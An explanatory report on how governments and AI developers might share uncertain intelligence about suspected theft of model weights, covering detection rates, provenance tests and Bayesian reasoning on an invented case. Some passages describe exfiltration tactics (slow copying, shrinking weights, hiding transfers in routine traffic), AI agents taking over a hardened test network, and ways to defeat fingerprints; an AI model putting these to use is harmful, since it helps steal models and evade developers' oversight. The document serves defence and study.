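# Sharing uncertain intelligence about suspected theft of AI model weights between governments and AI developers

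## What theft of model weights is, and why no one party sees all the evidence

Theft of model weights is the unauthorised copying of the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Security specialists call this exfiltration, a term for any unauthorised transfer of data out of the systems that hold it. A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Governments care about theft because rival states have reasons to want these models without paying to build them. As of December 2026, no case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. An intelligence agency may still suspect such a theft on evidence that would not persuade a court, while the company has noticed nothing.

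A language model turns text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers of calculation to predict the next fragment of text. The weights are, roughly, the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training on an enormous quantity of text adjusts them a little at a time until the predictions become good. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, suitable chips and a description of how the layers fit together (the model's architecture) can run the model.

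In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained why weights are an attractive target. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a developer also needs the data and research that make the training work. A thief gets the trained model without any of this. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, and noted that a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. Those prices are for an earlier generation of models, but a copy is valuable because running a model costs far less than building one. The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer can monitor how customers use its model, block an account or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy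 running on someone else's machines.

Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place and the model working as before, so the developer can detect the theft only by noticing the copying while it happens or finding traces of it afterwards. The weights of frontier models run to terabytes, and RAND expected this size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Size helps less if the thief copies the weights slowly. Sending two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and an outflow at that rate may well set off an alarm. At a hundredth of the speed, the same copy takes between two and three weeks and looks far more like ordinary traffic.

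RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. People learned of those leaks because copies appeared online, but a state that had stolen weights would probably keep its copy private.

### Four things that people call stealing a model

A headline about a "stolen" AI model can refer to any of four events, which leave different evidence and call for different responses.

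Strictly speaking, theft of weights gives the thief a working copy. The closest recent example involves criminals and, as far as anyone has disclosed, no frontier model. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Its inquiry into the earlier one found that the intruders had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese-language summary by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists unfinished model weights among the data the attackers accessed, though they may not have taken a copy. The company's first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that model data had leaked, and the finding about incomplete models came a month later.

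Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends the target model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers, which transfers abilities without transferring the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as an attack meant to capture a model's outputs and understand its reasoning before training a different model. Distillation also has ordinary uses, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The prominent hostile example is the campaign that American agencies alleged in September 2026, in an advisory naming six Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

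Someone can also gain access to a running model without permission. In April 2026 a small group that communicated over a private Discord channel reached Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked knowledge of the company's past practices, according to Bloomberg's reporting as relayed by Fortune (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Intruders of this kind can use the model until the developer cuts off their access. After that, they still have any answers they saved, but they don't have a copy of the model.

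The last of the four is the theft of research know-how: the methods and design choices that make models better or cheaper to train. Know-how is valuable in itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A developer can hold a file of several terabytes on a few secured servers, but people can pick up a good idea from a conversation or a colleague's screen. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its systems. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites this incident in arguing for closer government help.

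The categories can overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a thief who takes the file may also get part of the know-how. The Cipher Brief describes a "take and transfer" route in which a company steals a model and then distils it into a smaller one. The product it released would contain none of the stolen weights, and an outsider testing it could easily explain its resemblance to the original as ordinary distillation.

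A developer that confuses distillation with weight theft will fix the wrong problem. It can respond to distillation by closing suspicious accounts and limiting how many questions a customer may ask. Those measures don't restrict the use of a model whose weights have already been stolen, so the developer has to assume that the thief will keep that model permanently. Its urgent task is then to find out how the thief got in before the thief returns to steal the next model.

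### Why governments keep the evidence secret

Governments classify information when they judge that its disclosure would harm national security. The United States uses three main levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in increasing order of the damage officials expect from a leak. To receive classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is official permission granted after a background check, and a work-related reason to see it, called a need to know. A company site that stores classified material also needs a clearance. Many of a developer's engineers will have no clearance, so the person best able to search the developer's logs may not be allowed to hear why the search matters.

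When an intelligence agency suspects that model weights have been stolen, it often needs to protect how it found out more than the fact of the theft. Intelligence officers speak of "sources and methods", meaning the people who pass them information, their access to foreign computers and communications, and the techniques they use. An agency can lose any of these by disclosing what it knows. Suppose it told a company that a particular folder had left the company's network on a particular night. If only five people in the foreign laboratory knew that date, and the warning got back to the laboratory, the laboratory's security service would have five suspects. A human source might be imprisoned or killed. If the source were technical, the agency would lose its access as soon as the laboratory changed its passwords or replaced its equipment, along with everything else it was learning from the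 same place.

The details that would help a developer most, such as dates, file names and the account the thief used, tend to be the ones that could identify the source. Careful wording can't fully resolve this conflict. An agency can remove those details and send a general warning that foreign spies are interested in AI companies, but competent security teams already believe that.

### Who holds which evidence

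The developer has logs that automatically record who signed in, which files they opened and how much data went out. It also has the original weights, which it can compare with a suspect model, and it knows its staff and contractors. What its alarms catch depends on what the company set them to look for, and an intruder with a genuine password may look like an employee at work. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes a similar problem in breaches involving personal data rather than weights. Uber said that an attacker used valid credentials belonging to Fireworks to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the supplier. Uber's alerts never fired. An empty alarm log is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, though it is stronger if the company watched the right places and kept the records for long enough.

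Cloud companies and security vendors work for many customers, so they can recognise a pattern where each victim sees only an isolated incident. In November 2026 Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant described a series of attacks in which criminals hijacked companies' paid access to AI models and resold it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the victims were spread across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region, and that fraudulent charges at some of them passed $100,000 in a day. Mandiant had responded to several of these incidents, so it could see that criminals were trading in stolen access, which a single victim could not tell from its own bill. These attacks involved unauthorised access to running models, but seeing across customers would be just as useful for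 detecting an intruder who tried to steal weights from several developers.

A supplier may also know about a customer's loss before the customer does. The software company Notion heard of the Fireworks incident on 2 November, and four days later Fireworks told it that the attackers might have reached data belonging to Notion's customers. But vendors see little outside the systems they run or the clients who hire them, and they rarely learn what thieves did with what they stole.

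Intelligence agencies may be able to fill that last gap. They can recruit a person inside a foreign laboratory, intercept messages between its managers or find copied files on a server abroad. The Cipher Brief argues that governments should be involved because companies lack the tools and legal authorities that states can use against other states. However, agencies do not automatically see a company's logs, and they may know little about what the company has built. The Cipher Brief warns of hackers who understand a developer's unreleased models better than American national security officials do. An agency that knows so little about a model could find a stolen copy and fail to recognise it. A developer that hears nothing from the agencies also has little reason to be reassured. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the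 House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

Sharing is valuable because it lets the parties combine such fragments. An agency might have a source who mentions a certain week in March. The developer's logs for that week might show a contractor's account reading an unusual number of files, which the security team had attributed to a backup. A cloud provider might know that the internet address behind the account had also appeared in an attack on another customer. Each of these has an innocent explanation, so nobody would act on one alone, but together they would justify a serious investigation. The parties can combine them only if someone is willing to share before the theft is proved.

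### An invented case

Suppose an intelligence agency has one human source, a junior employee of a state-backed AI laboratory in a rival country. The source reports overhearing colleagues say they were working from an American developer's model files, but has not seen any. The agency's analysts have also tested the laboratory's newest model and found odd similarities to one the developer sells. Both models make some of the same rare mistakes and decline certain requests in almost the same words. The developer has no alarms in its logs and does not know that anyone suspects a theft.

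Stolen weights would explain all of this, but so would distillation, if the colleagues used "model files" loosely to mean a collection of outputs from the developer's model. The source may also have misheard, repeated a boast, or be deceiving the agency on someone else's instructions. The lack of suspicious activity in the logs is consistent with an innocent explanation, but also with a thief who signed in with a real employee's password.

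The agency must decide what to say on evidence like this, to whom, and how firmly. If the theft is real and the agency keeps silent, the way in stays open and the developer may lose its next model too. A firm but mistaken warning could lead the company to halt work or suspect innocent staff, and would make the next warning easier to ignore. A detailed warning could expose the source, but without details the security team would have years of logs to search and no idea where to start. The agency could tell one cleared executive, the developer's whole security team, its cloud provider, a regulator, other developers or the public, but the wider the audience, the greater the chance that the rival hears of it.

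## Who first notices a sophisticated intrusion: governments, vendors or victims

An agency that suspects a theft the victim has missed is in a fairly common position. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual study of the break-ins the firm investigates, reports that 52% of victims in 2025 found the first sign of an intruder themselves. The rest heard from someone else, and in one case in seven the intruder told them.

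### The victim's own monitoring

Detection software compares a company's logs with a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches, for example when an account reads far more files than usual. An analyst then decides whether to dismiss the alert. If it looks serious, investigators work backwards through the logs to find out how the intruder got in and what they took.

Detection can fail before an analyst has anything to look at. Many companies rely on software that monitors laptops and servers, but espionage groups have moved to equipment that can't run it, such as routers and hypervisors (the programs that let one physical machine host many virtual ones). Mandiant describes intruders who control a hypervisor and copy a virtual machine's whole disk without logging in to that machine.

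Companies can also delete the logs of a break-in before they discover it. The BRICKSTORM back door, which intruders plant on network equipment, went unnoticed for an average of 393 days in the cases Mandiant saw. Companies commonly keep logs for 90 days, so a victim that starts looking after 393 days lost the record of the break-in about ten months earlier. When an alert does go off, security staff may overlook it among the many others. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites vendor data in which security alerts connected with AI tools rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and 94.1% of them were noise. This problem is probably severe for AI developers, whose staff use such tools more than almost anyone.

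The US State Department first noticed the theft of US government email in 2023. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys, a secret number that the company's servers use to confirm users' identities, and used it to forge credentials for other people's mailboxes. On 15 June the department's security staff spotted odd activity in its mail through an alert they had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alert relied on a log of access to individual mailboxes, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the next day. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts, reported in 2024 that the group had entered mail at 22 organisations and taken about 60,000 messages from the State Department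 alone. The board criticised Microsoft for failing to notice the loss of one of its most important secrets and leaving a customer to find it.

An AI developer should worry most that Microsoft never established how or when the key was stolen. Microsoft said that its log-retention policies had left it without records of the theft. Copying a key, like copying model weights, leaves the original in place. The State Department detected the thieves because they had to use the key on Microsoft's systems, in mailboxes that somebody was watching. A thief who runs stolen weights on private chips does not have to return to the developer's systems, where someone might notice.

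### A vendor who sees several customers

A security vendor usually starts with an intrusion at one customer. Its investigators collect traces of the intruder, such as internet addresses and file signatures, known as indicators of compromise. They then search for the same traces at other customers and warn any that match. This works only if the intruder reuses infrastructure or tools. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers now change their infrastructure quickly and write malware for specific operations, so defenders can no longer rely on lists of known traces alone.

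FireEye, the security vendor that traced the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, was also one of its victims. SolarWinds sold a network-management program called Orion. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, broke into the system that built Orion and hid a back door in updates released from March 2020. As many as 18,000 customers installed them, and the intruders exploited a much smaller group that included nine US federal agencies and about a hundred companies. Late that year FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. When asked, the employee knew nothing about it. FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion and published its findings on 13 December, with signatures that other customers could use to check for the back door.

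Wired reported in 2023 that US Justice Department staff had already noticed strange traffic in May 2020 from a server running a trial copy of Orion. They consulted Mandiant and SolarWinds, but nobody worked out what it meant. By December, however, a firm able to reverse-engineer the software had found the intruder in its own network and had strong reason to keep investigating.

AI developers can also detect intrusions, as security vendors do, because attackers are sometimes their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations at once. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, says Anthropic detected this within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Anthropic could see the whole campaign, but it would have seen nothing if the group had run an open model on the group's own machines, which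 is getting easier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that open models lagged frontier models by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025. It has since found a smaller gap, but that result predates the biggest recent improvements in frontier models.

### An agency on the intruder's side

Intelligence agencies can discover an intrusion by watching the attackers. An agency might break into the servers a hacking group works from, or recruit someone in the group's office. When the group connects to a new network, the agency sees the address, identifies the owner and considers whether it can warn them without exposing its own operation. The agency might also find stolen documents, or perhaps one day model files, on a machine that should not have them. It may then know what the thieves took but not when or how.

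The best public example is Dutch. In January 2018 the newspaper de Volkskrant and the television programme Nieuwsuur, relying on unnamed Dutch and American sources, reported that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had got into the network of a Russian hacking group, Cozy Bear, in the summer of 2014. The Dutch also took over a security camera and could see who came and went. That November they watched the group go after the State Department's network and alerted the Americans, who fought the intruders for control of it more or less in real time. (A correct warning can still come to nothing, as the FBI found when it telephoned the Democratic National Committee in 2015.)

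An intelligence agency can see a great deal through access like the Dutch had in Moscow, but very little after losing it. The Dutch access reportedly lasted between one and two and a half years. American officials later blamed the same group for SolarWinds, and no intelligence service is publicly known to have noticed that operation during the nine months between the first tainted updates and FireEye's announcement.

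### How often each route comes first

Mandiant's figures for how victims first learned of an intrusion are these:

| Who told the victim | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, ransomware cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 43% | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 44% |

Attackers who want money tell the victim about the intrusion, but a state that has stolen model weights wants to stay hidden, so a developer can't expect the kind of notification counted in the bottom row. Excluding that row, outside parties noticed the intrusion first in about 40% of the 2025 cases. Mandiant counts agencies and vendors together as outside parties, so its figures don't show which of the two is more often first.

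Intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports a median of nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider did. Outsiders tend to get the cases that victims have already missed, so the longer median doesn't show that they are slow. For espionage, which is closest to what AI developers worry about, the median was 122 days.

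These figures come from Mandiant's own investigations, and the sample is biased in at least two ways. Companies that catch an intruder early and deal with it quietly don't need to hire Mandiant, so the figures make victims look less alert than they are. The larger bias, which can't be measured, is that undiscovered intrusions are never investigated, so the count leaves out the most successful spies. If one intrusion stayed hidden for every one that came to light, victims would be catching 26% of intruders, not 52%. The 122-day median is also limited to spies who were eventually discovered. The data also omit an agency's suspicions whenever the agency decides it can't share them.

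### What is different about weights

The developer has some advantages. It can strictly limit how much data leaves the few servers that hold the weights. A thief also needs nearly all of a very large file, because half a model is close to useless, whereas a spy reading email can profit from a single message.

AI developers routinely move terabytes of model weights across their internal networks. They save snapshots at regular intervals during training and copy finished models to the data centres that serve customers, some of which belong to cloud companies. A thief who can disguise one more transfer as part of this traffic can copy the weights to a less guarded machine and send them out slowly from there. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 before sending them out would shrink two terabytes to half a terabyte, though it would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

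Theft by an insider is harder to notice, because some employees move weights as part of their job and a theft can look like routine work in the logs. Mandiant's closest measure of insiders is its data on North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities and so have genuine accounts. These workers also went unnoticed for a median of 122 days.

Many espionage cases run long because the spy wants future emails as well as current ones, and each extra day is another chance to get caught. Someone who wants one model can copy it and leave, after which only old logs or a discovery on the thief's side can reveal the theft.

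### Whether the 2025 figures still hold

Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Most successful intrusions still resulted from human error and neglected systems. The figures therefore come from a period when sophisticated intrusions still required patient, skilled people.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a result that makes this assumption look dated. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. Unlike their earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how the two OpenAI models took over the simulated company's research systems without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded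 in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

An intruder who needed 15 hours to gain control and another four and a half to send out two terabytes over a fast connection would finish within a day. The median victim that found its own intruder took nine days, so a developer with typical monitoring would learn of the theft only after it was over.

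A real developer's network would be harder to break into than AISI's test network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's reservations: the network was small, one Windows security feature was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. More important here, the network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alerts. AISI's result is strong evidence that skilled intrusion has become cheap, but the test did not measure whether defenders would have noticed the intrusions.

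Evidence is mixed on whether AI-run attacks are easy to detect. TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) reports that, according to security staff at the Black Hat conference, whose temporary network is among the most heavily attacked anywhere, AI agents try everything at once and set off every alarm. But Michael Freeman of the software company ServiceNow described a Chinese group whose agents make only a couple of probes every few days, too few to trigger automatic defences, while noisy decoy attacks keep the security team busy elsewhere. Freeman concedes that security vendors have an interest in exaggerating such threats. Still, slow attacks are now much cheaper, because people had to be paid while they waited and an agent that runs twice a week costs almost nothing.

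The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, although the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A senior official at the centre also thinks that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers do (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If clumsy AI attacks became very common, victims would catch a larger share of intrusions themselves and the median time to detection would fall. The next M-Trends could therefore look better while the position of AI developers gets worse, because neither figure would be evidence about the group making two probes a week.

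### What a developer can infer from hearing nothing

Suppose a developer has had no alarm and no call. Let *p* be the probability it would have given to a theft beforehand, and *m* the chance that a theft, had one happened, would have passed in silence. Leaving false alarms aside, the probability of a theft given the silence is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and half of all thefts would go unnoticed, silence lowers the probability of theft to about 5%. If four in five would go unnoticed, it lowers the probability only to about 8%. How far the probability falls depends on *m*, the share of thefts that would go unnoticed. *m* can't be estimated from M-Trends because that would require data on undiscovered cases.

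A developer can roughly estimate *m* for its own alarms by experiment. It can ask a trusted team to smuggle out a dummy file the size of its weights, by several routes and at several speeds, and count how often the security staff notice. If they catch nine attempts in ten, *m*, the chance of missing a theft, is 0.1, and the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of theft from 10% to about 1%. This estimate applies only to thieves no better than the trusted team, and only to the period the logs still cover. Half of the espionage cases that Mandiant counted went unnoticed for more than 122 days, so the absence of an alarm over the past month is very weak evidence that no theft occurred in that month.

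Silence from the government is much weaker evidence that no theft has occurred. To warn a developer, an agency must have access to the right foreign laboratory, see the stolen model there, recognise whose it is, and find a way to tell the developer. If these steps have chances of 30%, 50%, 70% and 50%, which may well be too high, a warning follows about one theft in twenty. Hearing nothing then lowers the developer's estimate of the chance of theft from 10% to roughly 9.5%. The developer also can't treat silence from the government and silence from its own alarms as independent evidence, since a thief careful enough to get past the alarms is likely to be careful about hiding the model at home as well.

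Agencies don't normally tell developers when they have looked and found nothing, so a developer who hears nothing can't tell whether an agency has no suspicion or is withholding one. The developer in the invented case is in this position.

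## Judging whether a rival's model rests on stolen weights

The agency in the invented case has a model to examine as well as a source to question. The similarities between that model and the American one could come from stolen weights or from distillation. The two models could also be similar because they learned from much the same public text, even if the laboratory built its own independently. Analysts have to choose among the same three explanations when a rival's model suddenly becomes much more capable.

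### What each explanation predicts

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Close to the original's on any subject, until the thief retrains the model | Close on the subjects the distiller asked about | Close where both models learned from similar text |
| Mistakes | Rare ones in common, even on inputs nobody would think to try | Those that turn up in ordinary answers | Mostly common ones |
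| Architecture | The original's, or a modified form of it | The rival's own | The rival's own |
| Computing power | Little for training | A full training run, plus heavy use of the developer's model | A full training run |
| Timing | Any time after the theft, even before the original's release | After the distiller gains access to the original | After a series of earlier models and papers |

A model's answers and mistakes are the easiest evidence to observe, but they are poor evidence for telling theft from distillation, because a distiller trains its model to answer as the original does. Even unrelated models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Analysts therefore need to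 find mistakes that the two models share and other models don't make.

Architecture is a more useful clue, because weights only work in the arrangement of layers they were trained for, whereas a distiller can use any design. The clue fails if the rival took the "take and transfer" route and distilled a stolen model into one of its own design.

If a rival's model seems to have been distilled from a developer's, the developer's customer records may hold the best clue to whether the rival used the developer's service or a stolen copy. Distilling through the service takes a great many queries, which a rival with a stolen copy can run on that copy instead. A developer that sees a strong resemblance but no suspicious traffic should therefore suspect theft more, but only somewhat, since distillers spread their queries over thousands of accounts and go through resellers who hide where the queries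 come from.

### When the rival publishes its weights

Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A developer that suspects one of them of theft can compare the published weights with its own.

Comparing the models' weights can separate theft from distillation. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different numbers end up with weights that don't correspond in detail, even if they learned from identical text. The same is true of a distilled model that starts from its own random numbers, however closely it imitates the original's answers.

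Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a test with a known error rate. Each layer of a model contains many units, and their order doesn't matter as long as their connections move with them. In unrelated models, the order in one has nothing to do with the order in the other. The researchers shuffled one model's units many times and checked whether the real order matched the other model better than the shuffled orders did. If the models are unrelated, the real order has a one in a hundred chance of matching better than all of 99 shuffled ones. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open models, their tests correctly identified every related pair.

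A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units before publishing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test, which first matches each unit in one model with a unit in the other that responds similarly to the same text. This test doesn't give an exact error rate, but it worked even when a model had been deliberately disguised or its architecture changed. It could also identify which parts of one of Meta's Llama models had been used in a smaller one.

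A dispute in July 2025 shows what can go wrong without a measured error rate. A group calling itself HonestAGI compared Pangu Pro MoE, whose weights Huawei had just published, with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. For each model, it measured how much the weights varied in the attention part of each layer, which relates the words of a text to one another. The resulting layer-by-layer profiles had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, and HonestAGI concluded that Huawei had built Pangu by expanding Qwen.

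Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having trained Pangu on top of another company's model. A reply posted in the Pangu team's name applied HonestAGI's method to other models, and Baichuan2-13B, from a different Chinese company, scored 0.87 against an older version of Qwen. If two models with no known connection can score 0.87, Pangu's score of 0.927 is much weaker evidence of copying. An anonymous author who claimed to have worked on Pangu then alleged that colleagues had copied competitors' models. Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

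The Pangu dispute was about whether Huawei had passed off Alibaba's work as its own, not about secret weights, since anyone could download Qwen. But the evidence was much like that in the invented case, with a technical resemblance and an alleged insider. Both models' weights were public, so a test that works even when the architecture has been changed, like the one Zhu and colleagues designed, would have been better evidence than a correlation with no error rate.

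### When only the answers are visible

If the rival keeps its weights private but sells access to the model, analysts can send the model questions and study its replies. Researchers call this black-box testing. A pattern in the replies that identifies a model is its fingerprint.

In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave two models the same prompts and tested whether they produced the same next word fragment significantly more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and the test found 80 to 90% of the related pairs. The models had at most 4 billion weights, while frontier models have hundreds of billions or more.

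Those figures look better than they would in an investigation, because the benchmarks contained many related pairs. Suppose a test catches 85% of copies and wrongly flags one unrelated model in twenty. If the chance of theft was 5% beforehand, a positive result raises it only to 47%. The test was designed to find models adapted from another model's weights, but it could also flag a distilled model, because its maker trained it to agree with the original.

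*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that may be better at separating the two. A model retains text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text, so a developer that shuffles its training text at random leaves a trace of that particular order in the weights. To test a suspect model, the developer checks whether the model predicts the later texts better. An unrelated model's predictions should not follow the developer's random order. In tests on more than 40 models adapted from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, the odds against a chance match were at least a hundred million to one in all but six cases.

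A distilled model should show much less of this pattern, because the distiller sees only the original model's answers. It may still show some, because the researchers could also detect the training order in text that a model had written. For the method to work, the developer must have kept a record of its training order, and the suspect model's replies must reveal how much probability it assigns to a text. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

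Developers can also prepare for theft by training a model to give a fixed reply to a secret nonsense phrase. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found that such markers survived further training. Someone who stole the weights would also copy the marker, while someone who distilled the model without ever sending the phrase probably would not.

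An agency can't run most of these tests alone, because the developer holds the weights, the training order and the secret phrases. If the agency asks for them only after it becomes suspicious, the developer will learn that it suspects theft. Developers could partly solve this by routinely giving the agency a set of secret phrases for every new model. The agency could then test any suspect model it could reach without telling anyone which one or why.

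The crudest black-box test is to ask a model who made it. The survey *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that about 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in fewer than 1% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be the Chinese model DeepSeek when asked in Chinese.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* shows how easily a model can pick up the wrong name. The researchers collected Claude Sonnet 4's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, removed anything that named a model or a laboratory, and briefly trained other models on the rest. A version of the open model OLMo 3 then called itself Claude in 52.8% of its answers, compared with 2.8% after the same training on human-written answers. This is probably because the web text models learn from contains many conversations labelled as Claude's, so a model that has learned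 to write like Claude also gives its name. When the researchers rewrote the answers in broken "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models they tried. The retrained models also tended to name older and more famous versions than the one whose answers they were trained on. The experiment was small, with one run per set-up, but it is a good reason not to treat a wrong name as proof of large-scale distillation, let alone theft.

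None of these tests works if the rival uses the copy in secret. A state could run a stolen model inside an intelligence service, or use it to write code for its own laboratories, without letting outsiders query it. The agency would then have only its intelligence sources to rely on.

### The invented case in numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to combine evidence of different kinds. The analyst gives each explanation a starting probability, called a prior, and multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true. Dividing each result by their total gives the new probabilities. All the numbers here are invented:

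| | Theft | Distillation | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Chance of the observed similarities | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability after the similarities | 10% | 79% | 11% |
| Chance of the source's report | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the report | 31% | 61% | 8% |

For the similarities, the three products are 0.045, 0.36 and 0.05, which sum to 0.455. The probability of theft is therefore 0.045 / 0.455, or about 10%. The similarities make independent work much less likely, but they barely help to distinguish theft from distillation. Distillation was nine times as likely as theft before the analysts compared the models, and eight times as likely afterwards.

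The source's report makes more difference. A report of theft is four times as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't, so distillation is now only twice as likely as theft. At 31%, theft is still "unlikely" on the probability scale that American intelligence analysts use, but few companies would ignore that much chance that their best model had been stolen.

The result depends heavily on the prior, which is the number with the least evidence behind it because there is no public record of confirmed thefts to estimate it from. An analyst who started with a 10% probability of theft and 40% of distillation would end with a 49% probability of theft.

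The table gives the source's report the same chance under distillation as under independent work. This probably favors the theft explanation too much, because the laboratory's staff might use the words "model files" loosely. If the chance of such a report under distillation is 0.3, the probability of theft falls from 31% to 19%.

The agency might therefore learn more by asking the source how big the files were than by running another hundred comparisons of the two models' answers. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. A few million saved answers, at a few thousand characters each, would take up perhaps ten or twenty gigabytes. Asking could put the source at risk, though, and a junior employee may not know the files' size.

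A good fingerprint would help even more. Suppose a training-order test detects 60% of stolen copies and wrongly flags 1% of other models. A positive result would raise the probability of theft from 31% to 96%, and a negative one would lower it to 15%.

### One report counted twice

The calculation goes wrong if an analyst counts the same evidence twice, which can happen through what intelligence officers call circular reporting. Suppose the agency passes the source's report to an allied service, which removes the details that could identify the source and repeats the claim in its own report. When that report reaches the agency, an analyst may mistake it for confirmation from a separate source.

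If the analyst multiplies by 0.6 and 0.15 again, the probability of theft rises from 31% to 64%, and "unlikely" becomes "likely" without any new evidence. Counting the claim a third time would raise the probability to 88%. This mistake is easier to make when the ally has removed details to protect its sources, because those details would have shown where the claim came from.

One piece of evidence can also partly repeat another. The anonymous author in the Pangu dispute wrote after HonestAGI's analysis had spread online, and may have had independent knowledge or may have been reacting to the analysis. In the invented case, the junior employee's colleagues might have been joking about a blog post on the two models' resemblance. The source's report and the analysts' comparison would then have a common origin, and multiplying them as if they were independent would overstate the case for theft.

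An analyst can guard against this by asking whether the second report would exist if the first had never been written. An ally that can't reveal its source can usually still say whether its report relies on information the agency supplied.

### The claim about Kimi K3

In July 2026 the White House publicly alleged that a model had been developed using distillation. Nobody in the government claimed that the weights of an American model had been stolen, but the case still shows how much outsiders can infer from a resemblance, a jump in capability and an official claim whose basis they can't see.

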